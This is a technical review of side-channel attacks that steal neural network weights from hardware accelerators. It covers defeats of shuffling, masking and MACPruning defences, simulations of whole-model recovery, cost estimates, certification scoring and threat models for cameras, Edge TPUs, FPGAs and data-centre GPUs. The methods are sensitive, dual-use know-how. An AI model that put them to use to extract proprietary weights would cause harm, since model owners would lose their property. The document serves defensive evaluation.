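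Shuffling puts the multiplications in a new random order for every run. According to *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), spreading an operation over p positions multiplies the number of measurements the attacker needs by p². This is the same calculation as for jitter, with p in place of k. For a neuron with 64 weights, the factor is 4,096.

CPA doesn't require knowing the order in which the weights are processed, so shuffling them gives far less protection than *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) claims. The paper argues that the attacker has to account for every possible order, about 10⁸⁹ for 64 weights, and that this would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years. But a given weight comes first in one run out of 64 on average, and over enough runs its effect shows up at that position. The paper's attack on the unshuffled network needed 100 traces,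 so by the p² rule an attack on the shuffled one would need about 410,000. At the paper's assumed speed of 1,000 traces a second, that takes about seven minutes.

The same researchers found a much quicker way to defeat shuffling in software. Programs usually shuffle with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list from the end and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. For the entry at position i, the program picks its partner by computing

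j = r mod (i + 1),

where r is a random number. The Arm Cortex-M0+ they tested has no circuit for division, so it works out this remainder in many small steps, and both the time and the power depend on r. The attacker already knows i, because it counts down by one each time. With classifiers trained beforehand, Ganesan and colleagues recovered r from a single trace with 100% accuracy. An attacker can then put the pieces of every trace back in their original order and carry out CPA as usual.

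Software shuffling also increased the running time by an average of 101% across seven models. The researchers therefore propose a circuit inside the processor that picks the next multiplication without a division. It adds 0.56% to the running time and about 2.5% to the chip's area.

A formal check of the circuit found no leak of the shuffled order, but the test against CPA was weak. It used 200 traces, and the researchers report that 1,000 made no difference. By the p² rule, even a working attack would need far more traces than that to overcome full shuffling of 64 weights. The circuit also shuffles only partially. It divides the weights into 16 groups, then repeatedly picks a group at random and takes the next weight in that group. The first weight in each group therefore comes first in one run out of 16, rather than one in 64. Recovering it should take roughly 16² × 100 = 25,600 traces,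 or more if the order of the neurons is also random.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) repairs the software version instead. Its program hides j behind a random factor and avoids the division that would reveal it. This takes 4% longer than ordinary software shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for 1,000. The program was tested with CPA on a small network running on a Cortex-M4. The repair should stop an attacker from reading the order out of a single trace, but the p² rule still applies.

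How much protection shuffling still provides depends on how long the attacker can keep measuring. Puškáč and colleagues call it impractical to attack a shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, citing an earlier estimate by Brosch and colleagues that this would take about 47 million measurements. At 30 measurements a second, the attack would take 18 days, which is a long time for a thief but not for the device's owner. If the chip leaks each product separately, the attacker can also add up the readings from all p positions. When noise dominates, this lowers the factor by which shuffling increases the number of measurements from p² to about p.

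Partial sums are harder to attack than separate products because each sum depends on which weights came before it. Shuffling should therefore be more effective on accelerators that leak only partial sums. However, the first partial sum in each run is a single product, so the attacker can still target it with the full p² increase in measurements.

The partial recovery of one weight by Mikulec and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a small practical success against shuffling.

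## Whether recovering a few weights means recovering a whole model

Attacks on GPUs have so far recovered weights from no more than the first two layers of a network, while even a small image network has hundreds of thousands of weights in many layers. An attacker who wants all of them has to repeat the attack, and each repetition relies on earlier results, because predicting a partial sum requires knowing every earlier weight in the same sum and every weight in the layers before it.

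Researchers often avoid this problem by supplying the correct earlier values. In *Kraken*, the far-field attack on each weight started with seven known neighbours. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attack in *BarraCUDA* also used the true earlier weights and inputs instead of recovered ones. This is a reasonable way to test whether a particular weight leaks, but a real attacker wouldn't have the true values.

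Suppose an attack gets each weight right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent. It would recover a whole nine-weight kernel 99.1% of the time, but a kernel with 1,152 weights only 32% of the time. In a network with 11 million weights, about 11,000 would be wrong. How much that matters depends on the size of the errors and how they affect the recovery of later weights.

### How much error a copy can tolerate

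Horváth and colleagues simulated errors in recovered weights by adding random noise to the weights of image networks trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how well the altered networks still classified pictures. They quantified the noise as the correlation between the original and altered weights. MobileNet needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its accuracy above 77.8%.

A correlation so close to 1 is easier to judge as an error size. If the noise is independent of the weights and its standard deviation is r times theirs, the correlation is

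ρ = 1/√(1 + r²).

For ρ = 0.9994, r is about 0.035, so MobileNet tolerates typical errors of about 3.5% of the spread of its weights. DenseNet-121 stayed above 80% accuracy with a correlation of 0.997, which corresponds to errors of about 8%. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27, so a deeper network isn't always more fragile. Depth did matter among networks of the same family, however, as ResNet-152 was more sensitive than ResNet-18.

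Horváth and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cannot recover MobileNet because the best extraction accuracy so far is 99.75%. That comparison is unreliable because MobileNet's threshold is a correlation, not a percentage of correct weights. If 0.25% of the weights have the wrong sign and the rest are perfect, the correlation is about 0.995, which is too low for MobileNet, but if the same weights are wrong only in their last bit, it is practically 1.

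The simulation also adds noise to a finished copy, so it leaves out the errors that build up when an attacker uses one wrong weight to work out the next. Horváth and colleagues address this buildup only with a calculation, in which the variance of the error grows 27-fold from MobileNet's first layer to its second.

### Recovering whole networks from a perfect signal

Qaiss and colleagues simulated the whole chain of weight recovery. They computed every partial sum in a trained network and gave the attacker the exact number of bits that changed at each step, without noise or timing errors. The attacker knew the architecture and the inputs, but had to base every later prediction on the weights already recovered. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the attacker considered all values between about −5 and 5.

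The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy of each network about as accurate as the original. All three networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The figure for the AES cipher, included for comparison, is the number of traces needed to recover the exact key.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | One step of the cipher | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
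| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

An exact copy is much harder to get. The attack recovered the first layer of the small network perfectly with relatively few traces, but it still had wrong weights in several deeper layers after 150,000 traces.

Qaiss and colleagues also did not try to recover the batch normalisation parameters, the four stored numbers per channel that these networks use to rescale values between layers. The small network has 1,792 of these numbers, and a real attacker would need them too, unless the maker's software had merged them into the weights.

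In simulations on VGG-11, Horvath and colleagues' *BarraCUDA* attack needed more traces for deeper layers. It recovered the second layer approximately with 500 traces, but needed 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Horvath and colleagues had expected no increase, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and doubt that the attack would work on language models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

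How fast the number of traces grows is less clear. If it had kept doubling, the eleventh layer of VGG-11 would have needed 256,000 traces, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Three networks with different designs are also too few to predict how many traces a fourth would need.

### Why a perfect signal is not enough

Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. The 16-bit floating-point format stores only ten bits after the leading 1, so the numbers it can represent are further apart as they get larger. Near 0.1 they are about 0.00006 apart, and between 8 and 16 they are about 0.008 apart.

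Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1 and the weight is 0.1. The chip can't store 8.1 exactly, so it rounds to the nearest number it can store, 8.1015625. The next possible weight, 0.10004, gives the same stored total, and so do 125 other candidates. The predicted signal is the same for all of them, so an attacker can't tell them apart even with a perfect measurement of this run.

Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. The correct value and its closest competing value collided for about a quarter of the inputs for the first weight in a sum, and about half for the second. Late in long sums the rate approached 100%, because the running total tends to grow while the products do not. Without noise, the attacker can find the right candidate from a few runs in which the candidates differ, but may have to record a great many runs to get those few.

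Rounding also limits the damage from a wrong guess. When Qaiss and colleagues changed the last bit of one weight in a 576-weight kernel, more than 80% of the partial sums were correct again within a few steps. ReLU removes errors too, since it turns negative numbers into zero even if they are slightly wrong. Small errors therefore tend to fade within a sum, whereas Horváth and colleagues calculated that they would grow. A last-bit error is at most about 0.1% of a weight, far below the 3.5% that MobileNet tolerated. This helps explain how a copy with many wrong weights can work as well as the original.

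Deeper layers are also harder because correlation power analysis (CPA) needs varied inputs, and the values reaching these layers vary less. A classifier reduces many different pictures to a few answers, and ReLU sets many of the intermediate values to zero. The attacker can counteract this by choosing better pictures. Random pixels, which many earlier experiments used, gave the most errors in nearly every layer, and real photographs gave far fewer. This favours an attacker who owns the camera, who can easily show it ordinary scenes but would struggle to show it random pixels.

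The attacker can also choose which position in the picture to target, since a kernel uses the same weights at many positions. With 40,000 traces and one fixed position, the attack on VGG-11 failed. When the attacker picked the position with the most varied inputs for each weight, the copy reached the original's accuracy of 92.78%. The attacker has no such choice in a fully connected layer, which uses each weight only once per run. If the input to a weight is always zero, the attacker can't recover that weight, but the weight also doesn't affect the result for those pictures.

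The sign of the weights can be ambiguous too. In floating-point format, 3 and −3 differ only in the sign bit. After ReLU, all inputs are zero or positive, so flipping the sign of every weight in a kernel flips the sign of every partial sum. The number of one-bits then shifts by one, which doesn't affect the correlation, and the number of changed bits stays almost the same. Inputs of zero distinguish the two cases in principle, but in a test by Qaiss and colleagues the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.998, so even a little noise would hide the difference.

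In the small network, sign errors affected only the last layer, where a kernel with its sign reversed made the copy consistently misjudge one class. An attacker can find and fix this with a few labelled images. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, sign errors can occur in almost every layer. Qaiss and colleagues corrected them by checking which sign gave higher correlations in the next layer, but they demonstrated this only without noise.

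### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of σ bits to the simulated signal. The attacker needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy of the small network at σ = 4 and 400,000 at σ = 8. At σ = 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

This result is much worse than the usual rule for estimating the number of traces predicts. The number of changed bits in a random 16-bit word has a standard deviation of 2, so noise with σ = 16 gives a correlation of about 0.12. By the rule, 1,800 traces should be enough to recover one weight. But, as in the FPGA attack by Brosch and colleagues, the closest wrong candidates predict almost the same signal as the correct one. Trace counts for single, well-chosen weights are therefore a poor guide to the effort of recovering a whole model.

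To find a realistic σ, Qaiss and colleagues recreated the *BarraCUDA* experiment in their simulation. They used an EfficientNet with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces, and supplied the correct earlier values for each weight. With σ = 850, the results were consistent with those of the real attack. The same rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.002 for this σ and a requirement of 5 million traces, which fits the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed for its 16-bit weights.

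They kept the noise and number of traces the same, but switched to a trained EfficientNet-B0, used realistic pictures, and made the attacker rely on its own earlier results. The table shows how many weights the attack recovered bit for bit.

| | Random weights, correct earlier values supplied | Trained weights, errors carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (864 weights) | 741 (85.76%) | 293 (33.9%) |
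| Second layer (288 weights) | 220 (76.39%) | 5 (1.74%) |

The small image network did about as badly, with 38.3% of its first-layer weights recovered.

The comparison changes the weights, the pictures and the treatment of errors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also counts a weight as wrong even if only its last bit is wrong, so the 33.9% alone doesn't prove that the recovered first layer is useless. The second layer is stronger evidence, because an attacker who gets only 5 of its 288 weights right has almost no accurate information to use in recovering the third layer, unless many of the other weights are close to correct. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering the complete network would fail at this noise level, which seems right for the attack they simulated.

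### Attacks the simulations did not cover

The results apply to floating-point networks. Qaiss and colleagues leave open whether integer networks are easier to copy. This is a large gap for a threat model, because many accelerators in small devices, including Google's Edge TPU, run networks with 8-bit integer weights.

Using integers should remove some of the problems. Chips usually add up the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit register, which stores the total exactly, so rounding doesn't make neighbouring weights give the same result. Changing the sign of an integer also flips many bits instead of one. In the usual 8-bit format, 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101.

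Other problems remain, such as telling a weight from its double and working with the less varied inputs of deep layers. The attack on 8-bit weights in *BarraCUDA* did not go beyond the first layer. Integer networks may well be easier to copy, but nobody seems to have shown this for a complete trained network on an accelerator.

The simulated attacker also used only one moment in each run for each weight. *Kraken* showed that combining several moments can reduce the number of traces needed, in one example to about 10,000. The small network applies each kernel at 1,024 positions in its first two layers and at 64 in its last two convolutional layers. If noise were the only problem and an attacker could combine 64 equally informative, independent positions, the attack would need about 190,000 traces instead of 12.24 million.

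Real savings would probably be smaller, because some positions leak more than others and neighbouring positions process similar parts of the image. Combining positions also does not help with fully connected layers. The method in *Kraken* has worked only on a first layer, with most inputs set to zero, and Horvath and colleagues expect that an attack without chosen inputs would need more traces. Still, the trace counts from Qaiss and colleagues are for one method of attack, and another might need fewer.

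### When a rough or partial copy is enough

An attacker who only wants a working product can use the rough copy of the small network, which took 5,000 traces in the noise-free simulation. That copy also worked as well as the original for designing images that fool the original. A maker therefore can't rely on the difficulty of exact recovery to prevent copying.

Even when the attack breaks down partway through a network, the layers already recovered are of some use. The attacker can detect the breakdown because the best candidate no longer stands out from the rest. They can then keep the recovered layers, fill the others with random values and train the network on labelled pictures. Qaiss and colleagues found that the more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Misleading pictures designed on these copies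 also fooled the original more often.

But Qaiss and colleagues compared this with training a network from scratch. A real thief would more likely start from a public image network, whose early layers already detect edges and textures. The layers easiest to steal are often the ones a thief could download, so the benefit may be much smaller than the experiment suggests. The thief also needs suitable training data, and the experiment used pictures from CIFAR-10, the dataset used to train the original network.

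A secret adapter on a public model is a much smaller target, but it usually reaches into the deep layers too.

### Reading neuron states instead of weights

An attacker can recover weights without CPA. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used electromagnetic traces only to tell whether ReLU passes a neuron's value on or replaces it with zero. They then calculated the weights from the inputs at which the neuron switches between the two.

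At the switching point, the neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero. To find such a point, the attacker takes one input that turns the neuron on and another that turns it off, tests the input halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. Each point found this way gives one equation. Suppose a neuron with two inputs switches at (1, 1) and at (3, 2). If w is the second weight divided by the first, and b is the bias divided by the first weight, then

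1 + w + b = 0 and 3 + 2w + b = 0.

The solution is w = −2 and b = 1, so the weights could be 2 and −4 with a bias of 2, or any multiple of these. The next layer can compensate for the size of the multiple, so only its sign matters. To find the sign, the attacker tries both signs for a whole layer and keeps the one that makes the next layer's equations fit better.

| Network | Parameters | Runs of the network | Same answer as the original |
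|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.7 million | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

These results assume the attacker always reads the neuron's state correctly from a single trace. On the microcontroller that Coqueret and colleagues measured, a single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 correct readings, so only 0.2% of the points would be right. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces raises the success rate to 99.9% per reading and 96.1% per point, if the errors in repeated traces are independent. The larger network would then need about 870 million traces, or 11 months of recording at 30 traces a second. The shortened MobileNet would take two days. The attacker would also have to handle the 4% of points that are still wrong. Coqueret and colleagues propose a way to do this but haven't tested it.

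Errors also grow with depth in the shortened MobileNet, where the largest weight error was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden one. But most of the copy's disagreement with the original came from the final layer, which has no ReLU and which the researchers had to train instead of calculating. When they substituted the true final layer, the copy agreed with the original 99.56% of the time.

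The method avoids guessing weights from partial sums and needs neither a profiling device nor the network's scores for each class, but the attacker must control the inputs very precisely. A camera's owner, for example, can't show it a picture exactly halfway between two others and then keep halving the difference. The microcontroller also processed its neurons one at a time, and the researchers added a trigger around the ReLU step. An accelerator may apply ReLU to many neurons at once, which would make each neuron's state harder to read. The experiment is good evidence that a locked microcontroller needs more than protection against CPA, but it provides little evidence about accelerators.

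### The time needed to analyse 11 million weights

Suppose the traces do contain enough information. At the six minutes per weight reported in *BarraCUDA*, analysing the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 would take

11,000,000 × 6 minutes = 66 million minutes,

or about 125 years on one machine. An attacker can divide much of this work. Kernels in the same layer don't depend on one another, so 1,000 machines could in principle finish in about 46 days.

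The attacker can't divide the work completely among machines, because the weights within a kernel have to be recovered one after another. The largest kernels in ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights, which take 19 days at six minutes each. The attacker also has to finish each layer before starting the next. To go faster, several machines would have to share the candidates or traces for a single weight.

The cost of recovering a whole model depends heavily on the price of GPU time. In a 2024 conference talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated that recovering 5 million weights at five minutes each would cost $50,000 to $60,000, or about 13 cents per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 1.1 million GPU-hours for ResNet-18 would cost about $145,000. Qaiss and colleagues assume about $2.16 per GPU-hour, which would bring the total to $2.4 million. A large company or a government could afford either sum, but someone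 with suitable data could train a network of this size for far less.

Better measurements would also shorten the analysis, since fewer traces mean less time per weight. Qaiss and colleagues processed 200,000 noise-free traces of ResNet-18 in about 2,400 GPU-hours, less than a second per weight, for just over $5,000. The run still did not produce a complete copy, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

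## Judging a complete threat model for a given deployment

An assumption that suits one use of a threat model may be wrong for another. Someone testing a defence should assume a stronger attacker than is likely in practice, because a defence that survives such a test will probably survive weaker attackers too. An estimate of the risk to a product should instead assume only the capabilities a real attacker could plausibly get.

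The gap between the two widens with every assumption. Suppose an attack needs known inputs, a programmable copy of the chip, the firmware, a clean trigger and a month of undisturbed access, and a particular thief has an even chance of getting each. If the chances are independent, the thief gets all five about 3% of the time, whereas a test of a defence simply grants them. (They usually aren't independent. A laboratory that can get the firmware can probably get the chip as well, so the real figure would be higher.)

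### Which attackers the defences faced

The best-studied defence is masking. The chip splits each sensitive number into two random shares and never computes with the number itself. A pixel of 200 might become 130 and 70 in one run, and 15 and 185 in the next. The chip sums each set of shares separately, and the two totals add up to the correct sum. An attacker who knows the pixel can't predict either share, so ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA) has no predicted values to compare with the power measurements.

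*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) added masking to an FPGA accelerator for a binarized network. An attack succeeded after about 200 traces when the random numbers used for masking were switched off, but the same attack still failed after 100,000 traces when they were on.

A stronger attacker uses both shares at once. Suppose the chip splits a secret bit into two shares that are equal if the bit is 0 and different if it is 1. If the bit is 0, the shares contain either zero or two 1s, and if it is 1, they always contain exactly one. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, so the attacker can't tell them apart by comparing averages. But the squared distance from the average is 1 when the bit is 0, and 0 when it is 1. Dubey and colleagues squared their traces in this way, and the attack on the masked chip succeeded after about 3,700 traces.

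The paper claims protection only against attacks that use one share at a time (first-order attacks), and it reports a stronger attack to show that the measurements were good enough. The claim is fair, but a reader who remembers only that the chip resisted 100,000 traces will overestimate its security by a factor of 27. The 100,000-trace test was also less demanding for some secrets than for others. For example, it used only about twice the roughly 45,000 traces needed to recover four weights from the unprotected chip.

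Masking also needs adapting to neural networks. Ciphers use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so their shares have no sign. In a network, subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 from a pixel of 200 gives a negative result 21% of the time, compared with 80% for a pixel of 50, so the share's sign leaks information about the pixel. Dubey and colleagues computed the sign in a circuit designed to draw nearly constant power, but could still detect it after 40,000 traces.

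The paper describes its low-noise setup as very friendly to the attacker. That makes it suitable for testing the defence, but attacking a real product would probably take more than 3,700 traces.

A later design in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* masks the whole calculation and needs about five times as much logic as the unprotected version. The attacker in its threat model knows every logic gate, chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. The researchers recorded up to 2 million traces, which took a week, and found no first-order leakage except while the chip handled the input image. They also ran a second-order test, which looks for leakage from both shares together, and found none in the full design after a million traces. However, when they ran the same test on 32 copies of one small masked circuit, they found a leak within 500,000 traces. The full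 design may therefore leak to an attacker who records more traces.

One proposed target is resistance to a few million traces, on the grounds that an attacker could work out a similar network from a few million inputs and outputs without measuring anything. This target makes sense for a product that shows detailed outputs. It doesn't work for a door lock that only opens or stays shut, because the attacker can't copy the network that way. The target is also low when the attacker owns the device, because an owner can often record a few million traces within days.

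### How *Double Strike* broke a cheaper defence

In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defense that randomly skips some of a network's input pixels. The designer first marks the pixels that matter most to the network's accuracy. The program always processes these and skips each of the others with a fixed probability, such as 50%. The multiplications then happen at different times in each run, and the attacker doesn't know which products went into a partial sum. The number of traces needed for ordinary CPA should grow exponentially.

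*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) got around this by sorting the pieces of each trace before attacking. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Important pixels, unimportant pixels that are processed and skipped pixels each leave a pattern of a different length and shape. An attacker who recognises these patterns can leave the skipped pixels out of the predictions, then cut out the pieces of trace for important pixels and join them so that they line up from run to run.

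The researchers tested this on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They targeted 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons; 25 were important and ten were not. With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered three of the important weights, and the new method recovered 24. The new method also recovered all ten unimportant weights, because this chip leaks some weights during the multiplication that follows. Its total of 34 weights is the same as on the unprotected program.

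Rewriting the program so that it treats both kinds of pixel alike probably wouldn't make the defence work. The attacker can still see which pixels the program skips, and the program never skips important ones. An unimportant pixel with a 50% chance of being skipped has only about a one-in-a-million chance of never being skipped in 20 runs. Casalino and colleagues describe this version of the attack but didn't test it.

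They used the same threat model as Ding and colleagues, whose attacker already knew the program and could choose the inputs. The original analysis did not include an attack that used that knowledge. An evaluation that assumes a capable attacker may therefore still not be a demanding test.

The experiment is weaker as evidence about the risk to a product. Casalino and colleagues supplied the correct earlier weights for each attack and left out the first weight of every neuron. They had to write their own version of MACPruning because the original code wasn't available. They also tuned their pattern matching to minimise errors, which a thief couldn't count directly. These choices hardly affect the conclusion that the defence fails, but they make it difficult to estimate how long a thief would need.

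### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

Certification laboratories have a standard way to measure how much effort an attack takes. For smartcards, the current European version is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it the applicable version for certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025.

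Evaluators give each attack two scores and add them together for its total. The identification score covers the work of finding the attack, showing that it works and writing step-by-step instructions. The exploitation score covers the work of a different attacker who follows those instructions on another unit.

| Factor | What raises the score | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
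| Elapsed time | From under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | From a layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the target | From public information to secrets that a few employees know | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access | From fewer than 10 units to more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | From none to several kinds of specially made or very expensive tools | 0–7 | 0–8 |
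| Open samples | From freely available to never leaving the maker | 0–9 | None |

A product gets no rating if its easiest attack scores 15 or less. It counts as resistant to attackers with basic potential at 16 to 20, enhanced-basic at 21 to 24, moderate at 25 to 30, and high at 31 or more. *prEN 50764:2026*, a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, covers the moderate and high levels.

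An open sample is a unit on which the evaluator can run test software or switch off protections. ENISA's examples include a trigger signal at the start of an operation and a chip with its power-saving features disabled, both familiar from published attacks on neural networks. Evaluators estimate the effort with and without open samples and normally use the lower total. But the attack counts as impractical if it is impractical without the samples, the samples aren't public, and the maker formally confirms that users can't reach the same function on the product. Many development-board experiments would have to pass this test before anyone could apply them to a locked camera.

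The table below scores the attack in *Double Strike* against an imaginary industrial monitor that uses the same microcontroller and defence. The attacker wants all 160 weights of the first layer. The scores are this report's own, not those of Casalino and colleagues or a certification laboratory.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 | Under a month to rebuild the method and extend it from 35 weights to 160; under a day to repeat it |
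| Expertise | 5 | 2 | Implementing a newly published attack takes an expert; following instructions takes a proficient attacker |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 | The maker shares the firmware only under a confidentiality agreement; the instructions pass on what the second attacker needs |
| Access | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 10 units |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | A computer and a small capture board, together under €10,000 |
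| Open samples | 2 | None | Anyone can buy a board with this chip, but the attacker has to establish that it can stand in for the product |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 together: basic |

Another evaluator could reasonably score the capture board as specialised equipment. Its price makes it standard equipment, but ENISA also lists power analysis tools as an example of specialised equipment. Scoring it as specialised would add two points in each column and raise the total to 24, which is enhanced-basic.

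The rating depends more on whether every monitor contains the same weights. Under ENISA's rules, repeating an attack earns no points if the first attacker extracted a secret that all units share, because there is nothing left to repeat. If the maker trains a separate network for each factory, the total of 20 stands. If it sells one network to everybody, only the 13 points for finding the attack count, and the product gets no rating. The score for more expensive equipment would raise this to 15, still too low for a rating. Most camera and drone models use one network for all units, so their makers can't rely on attacks being hard to repeat, as the maker of a card with its own key can.

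The method also prevents evaluators from treating a partial result as a complete one. If an experiment reveals a few bytes of a key, they have to explain how an attacker would get the rest. Nobody has yet shown how to extract a whole trained network from a GPU, so an evaluator could reasonably enter "not practical" for elapsed time, which alone gives a high rating. If the maker wants to protect only the first layer, the same GPU would get a much lower rating, so the rating means little unless the evaluator states the goal.

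How long an attack can take and still be practical depends on the secret. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years but prefers to judge case by case. For example, if a maker replaces its network every year, the network will have lost much of its value by the time a two-year attack succeeds.

These rules were written with smartcards in mind, and a separate document covers larger equipment such as payment terminals, but neither is specific to neural network accelerators. Other certificates may not cover the accelerator. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for chips in connected devices, evaluates the component that provides basic security functions and focuses mainly on software attacks that can spread to many devices. Such a certificate doesn't show a buyer that the neural network in a camera is safe from an attacker with a probe.

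### RAND's tiers of attackers

The Common Criteria method measures the effort an attack takes, but a company also needs to know who might make that effort. A report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models sorts attackers into five tiers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the tiers as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The third tier is especially mixed, with both hackers and disgruntled employees.

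Side channels are one of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND lists. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and used their views to rate each attacker tier's chance of succeeding with each method in a single operation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Side channels were among the methods on which the experts disagreed most. Across all methods, they agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. The report therefore gives a leading AI company good reason to take side channels seriously, but it is poor evidence of how well they work.

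Even a high rating wouldn't mean that a state can read a model's weights from a GPU's radiation, because RAND counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Extracting an encryption key that protects them would count. Such a key is tiny, whereas RAND expects the weights of an advanced model to fill terabytes. One terabyte holds a trillion eight-bit weights. At one second per weight, analyzing them would take about 32,000 years on one machine, or one year on 32,000 machines. A state could perhaps supply that much computing, but it would first need traces that reveal enough to recover the deeper layers.

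RAND's tiers put money, skill and existing access on a single scale, which is convenient for planning a company's overall security but fits physical attacks less well. A small university laboratory may be better at measuring chips than a rich criminal gang, and a hobbyist who owns a camera has better access to it than a foreign intelligence service. A threat model for a side channel should therefore state the attacker's access and skills separately, even if it also names a tier.

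Both approaches treat repeating an attack as easier than developing it. RAND points out that a state can develop a technique once and use it many times, so each further theft costs much less than the first. The Common Criteria method has separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it.

### Four deployments compared

The table applies the evidence from earlier sections to four common cases. "Realistic" means that a plausible attacker could meet the main assumptions with demonstrated methods, not that an attack is likely.

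| Deployment and attacker | Assumptions that hold | Assumptions that fail or lack evidence | Easier route | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or drone with an embedded GPU; a competitor who buys one | Weeks of access, spare units, a development board with the same chip, ordinary pictures as inputs | Exact pixel values, inputs set to zero, correct weights beyond the first layers | Copy the model file if the maker left it unencrypted, or train a substitute on the outputs | Architecture realistic; some early weights realistic for a laboratory; no evidence for a whole network |
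| Product with an Edge TPU; a buyer | Weeks of access, development boards, a public compiler, a strong signal | Loading test models onto a locked product, a trigger pin, knowledge of the chip's registers | Read the model from the main processor's storage or on its way to the Edge TPU | Architecture realistic if a development board can replace the product; no evidence for weights |
| Rented FPGA; another customer | Voltage sensors that work on cloud hardware, accelerators built with public tools | Two customers on the same chip | Steal the victim's login, or supply part of the victim's design | Unrealistic for a stranger; architecture realistic for a supplier |
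| Data-centre GPU serving a language model; a member of the operator's staff | Some physical access, freely chosen text, similar GPUs for practice | Undisturbed measurements, known numeric inputs if the model is secret, steady timing, correct weights beyond the first layers | Copy the weights from storage or memory, or train a substitute on the answers | Token counts realistic; weights unrealistic for now |

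For the camera, the side-channel risk depends largely on how well the maker protects the model file. Mohammadi and colleagues note that some such devices have little protection against tampering. If a buyer can copy the file in an afternoon, masking the accelerator would waste money. Once the maker encrypts the file and locks the debugging ports, the side channel becomes a more attractive way to get the model, although the chip leaks no more than before. A maker should therefore reassess this risk after improving its other security.

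A captured military drone is harder to protect, because a state's specialists have the same physical access as its owner. They may have only one damaged unit, but they could practise on other boards with the same chip. The maker should assume that they will learn the architecture and possibly the weights of the first layers. A side-channel attack to recover private pictures from a shop's camera is less likely, because anyone who can open the camera and attach a probe could more easily install a camera of their own.

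The easiest way to steal a model from an Edge TPU product may be to intercept its weights before they reach the chip. The main processor has to send the chip a compiled model before the chip can run it, so the weights pass through other parts of the product. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* and Casalino and colleagues both assume that the attacker can't intercept weights on their way to the device. That assumption is reasonable in a test of a defence against power analysis, but it would leave this route out of a risk estimate for an Edge TPU product.

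Private inputs are more exposed on the Edge TPU than the weights are. The attacker needs a probe near the victim's own chip, so the risk is greater for equipment in public places than for a device in a locked room.

The judgement on rented FPGAs would change if a cloud provider began to share chips between customers, because recovering an architecture would quickly become realistic. The remote experiments described earlier are still far from recovering a full set of weights. A threat model that relies on the current policy of not sharing chips should give the date its author checked that policy.

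In a data centre, staff who could attach a probe may also be able to copy the weights, or know someone who can. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A threat model for this deployment should start with the people who can read the weights and how the operator would notice if they copied them. Side channels matter more if the operator has restricted that access well, or if a customer doesn't trust the operator.

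The architecture of a secret language model is also easier to get from people than from a power trace. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize it and leave the building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of a company's design knowledge. An attacker who shares a GPU with the victim may not need a probe either. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Leaky DNN that inferred a network's structure from delays as the GPU switched between programs.

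### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors should report the following even when an attack fails.

| What authors should state | What reviewers should ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the work tests a defence or estimates a risk | For a risk estimate, could one real attacker meet all the assumptions at once? |
| The secret and the measure of success | Does the percentage refer to layer settings, weights or the copy's answers? |
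| Who the attacker is, where they measure and for how long | Could that person measure there for that long without being stopped? |
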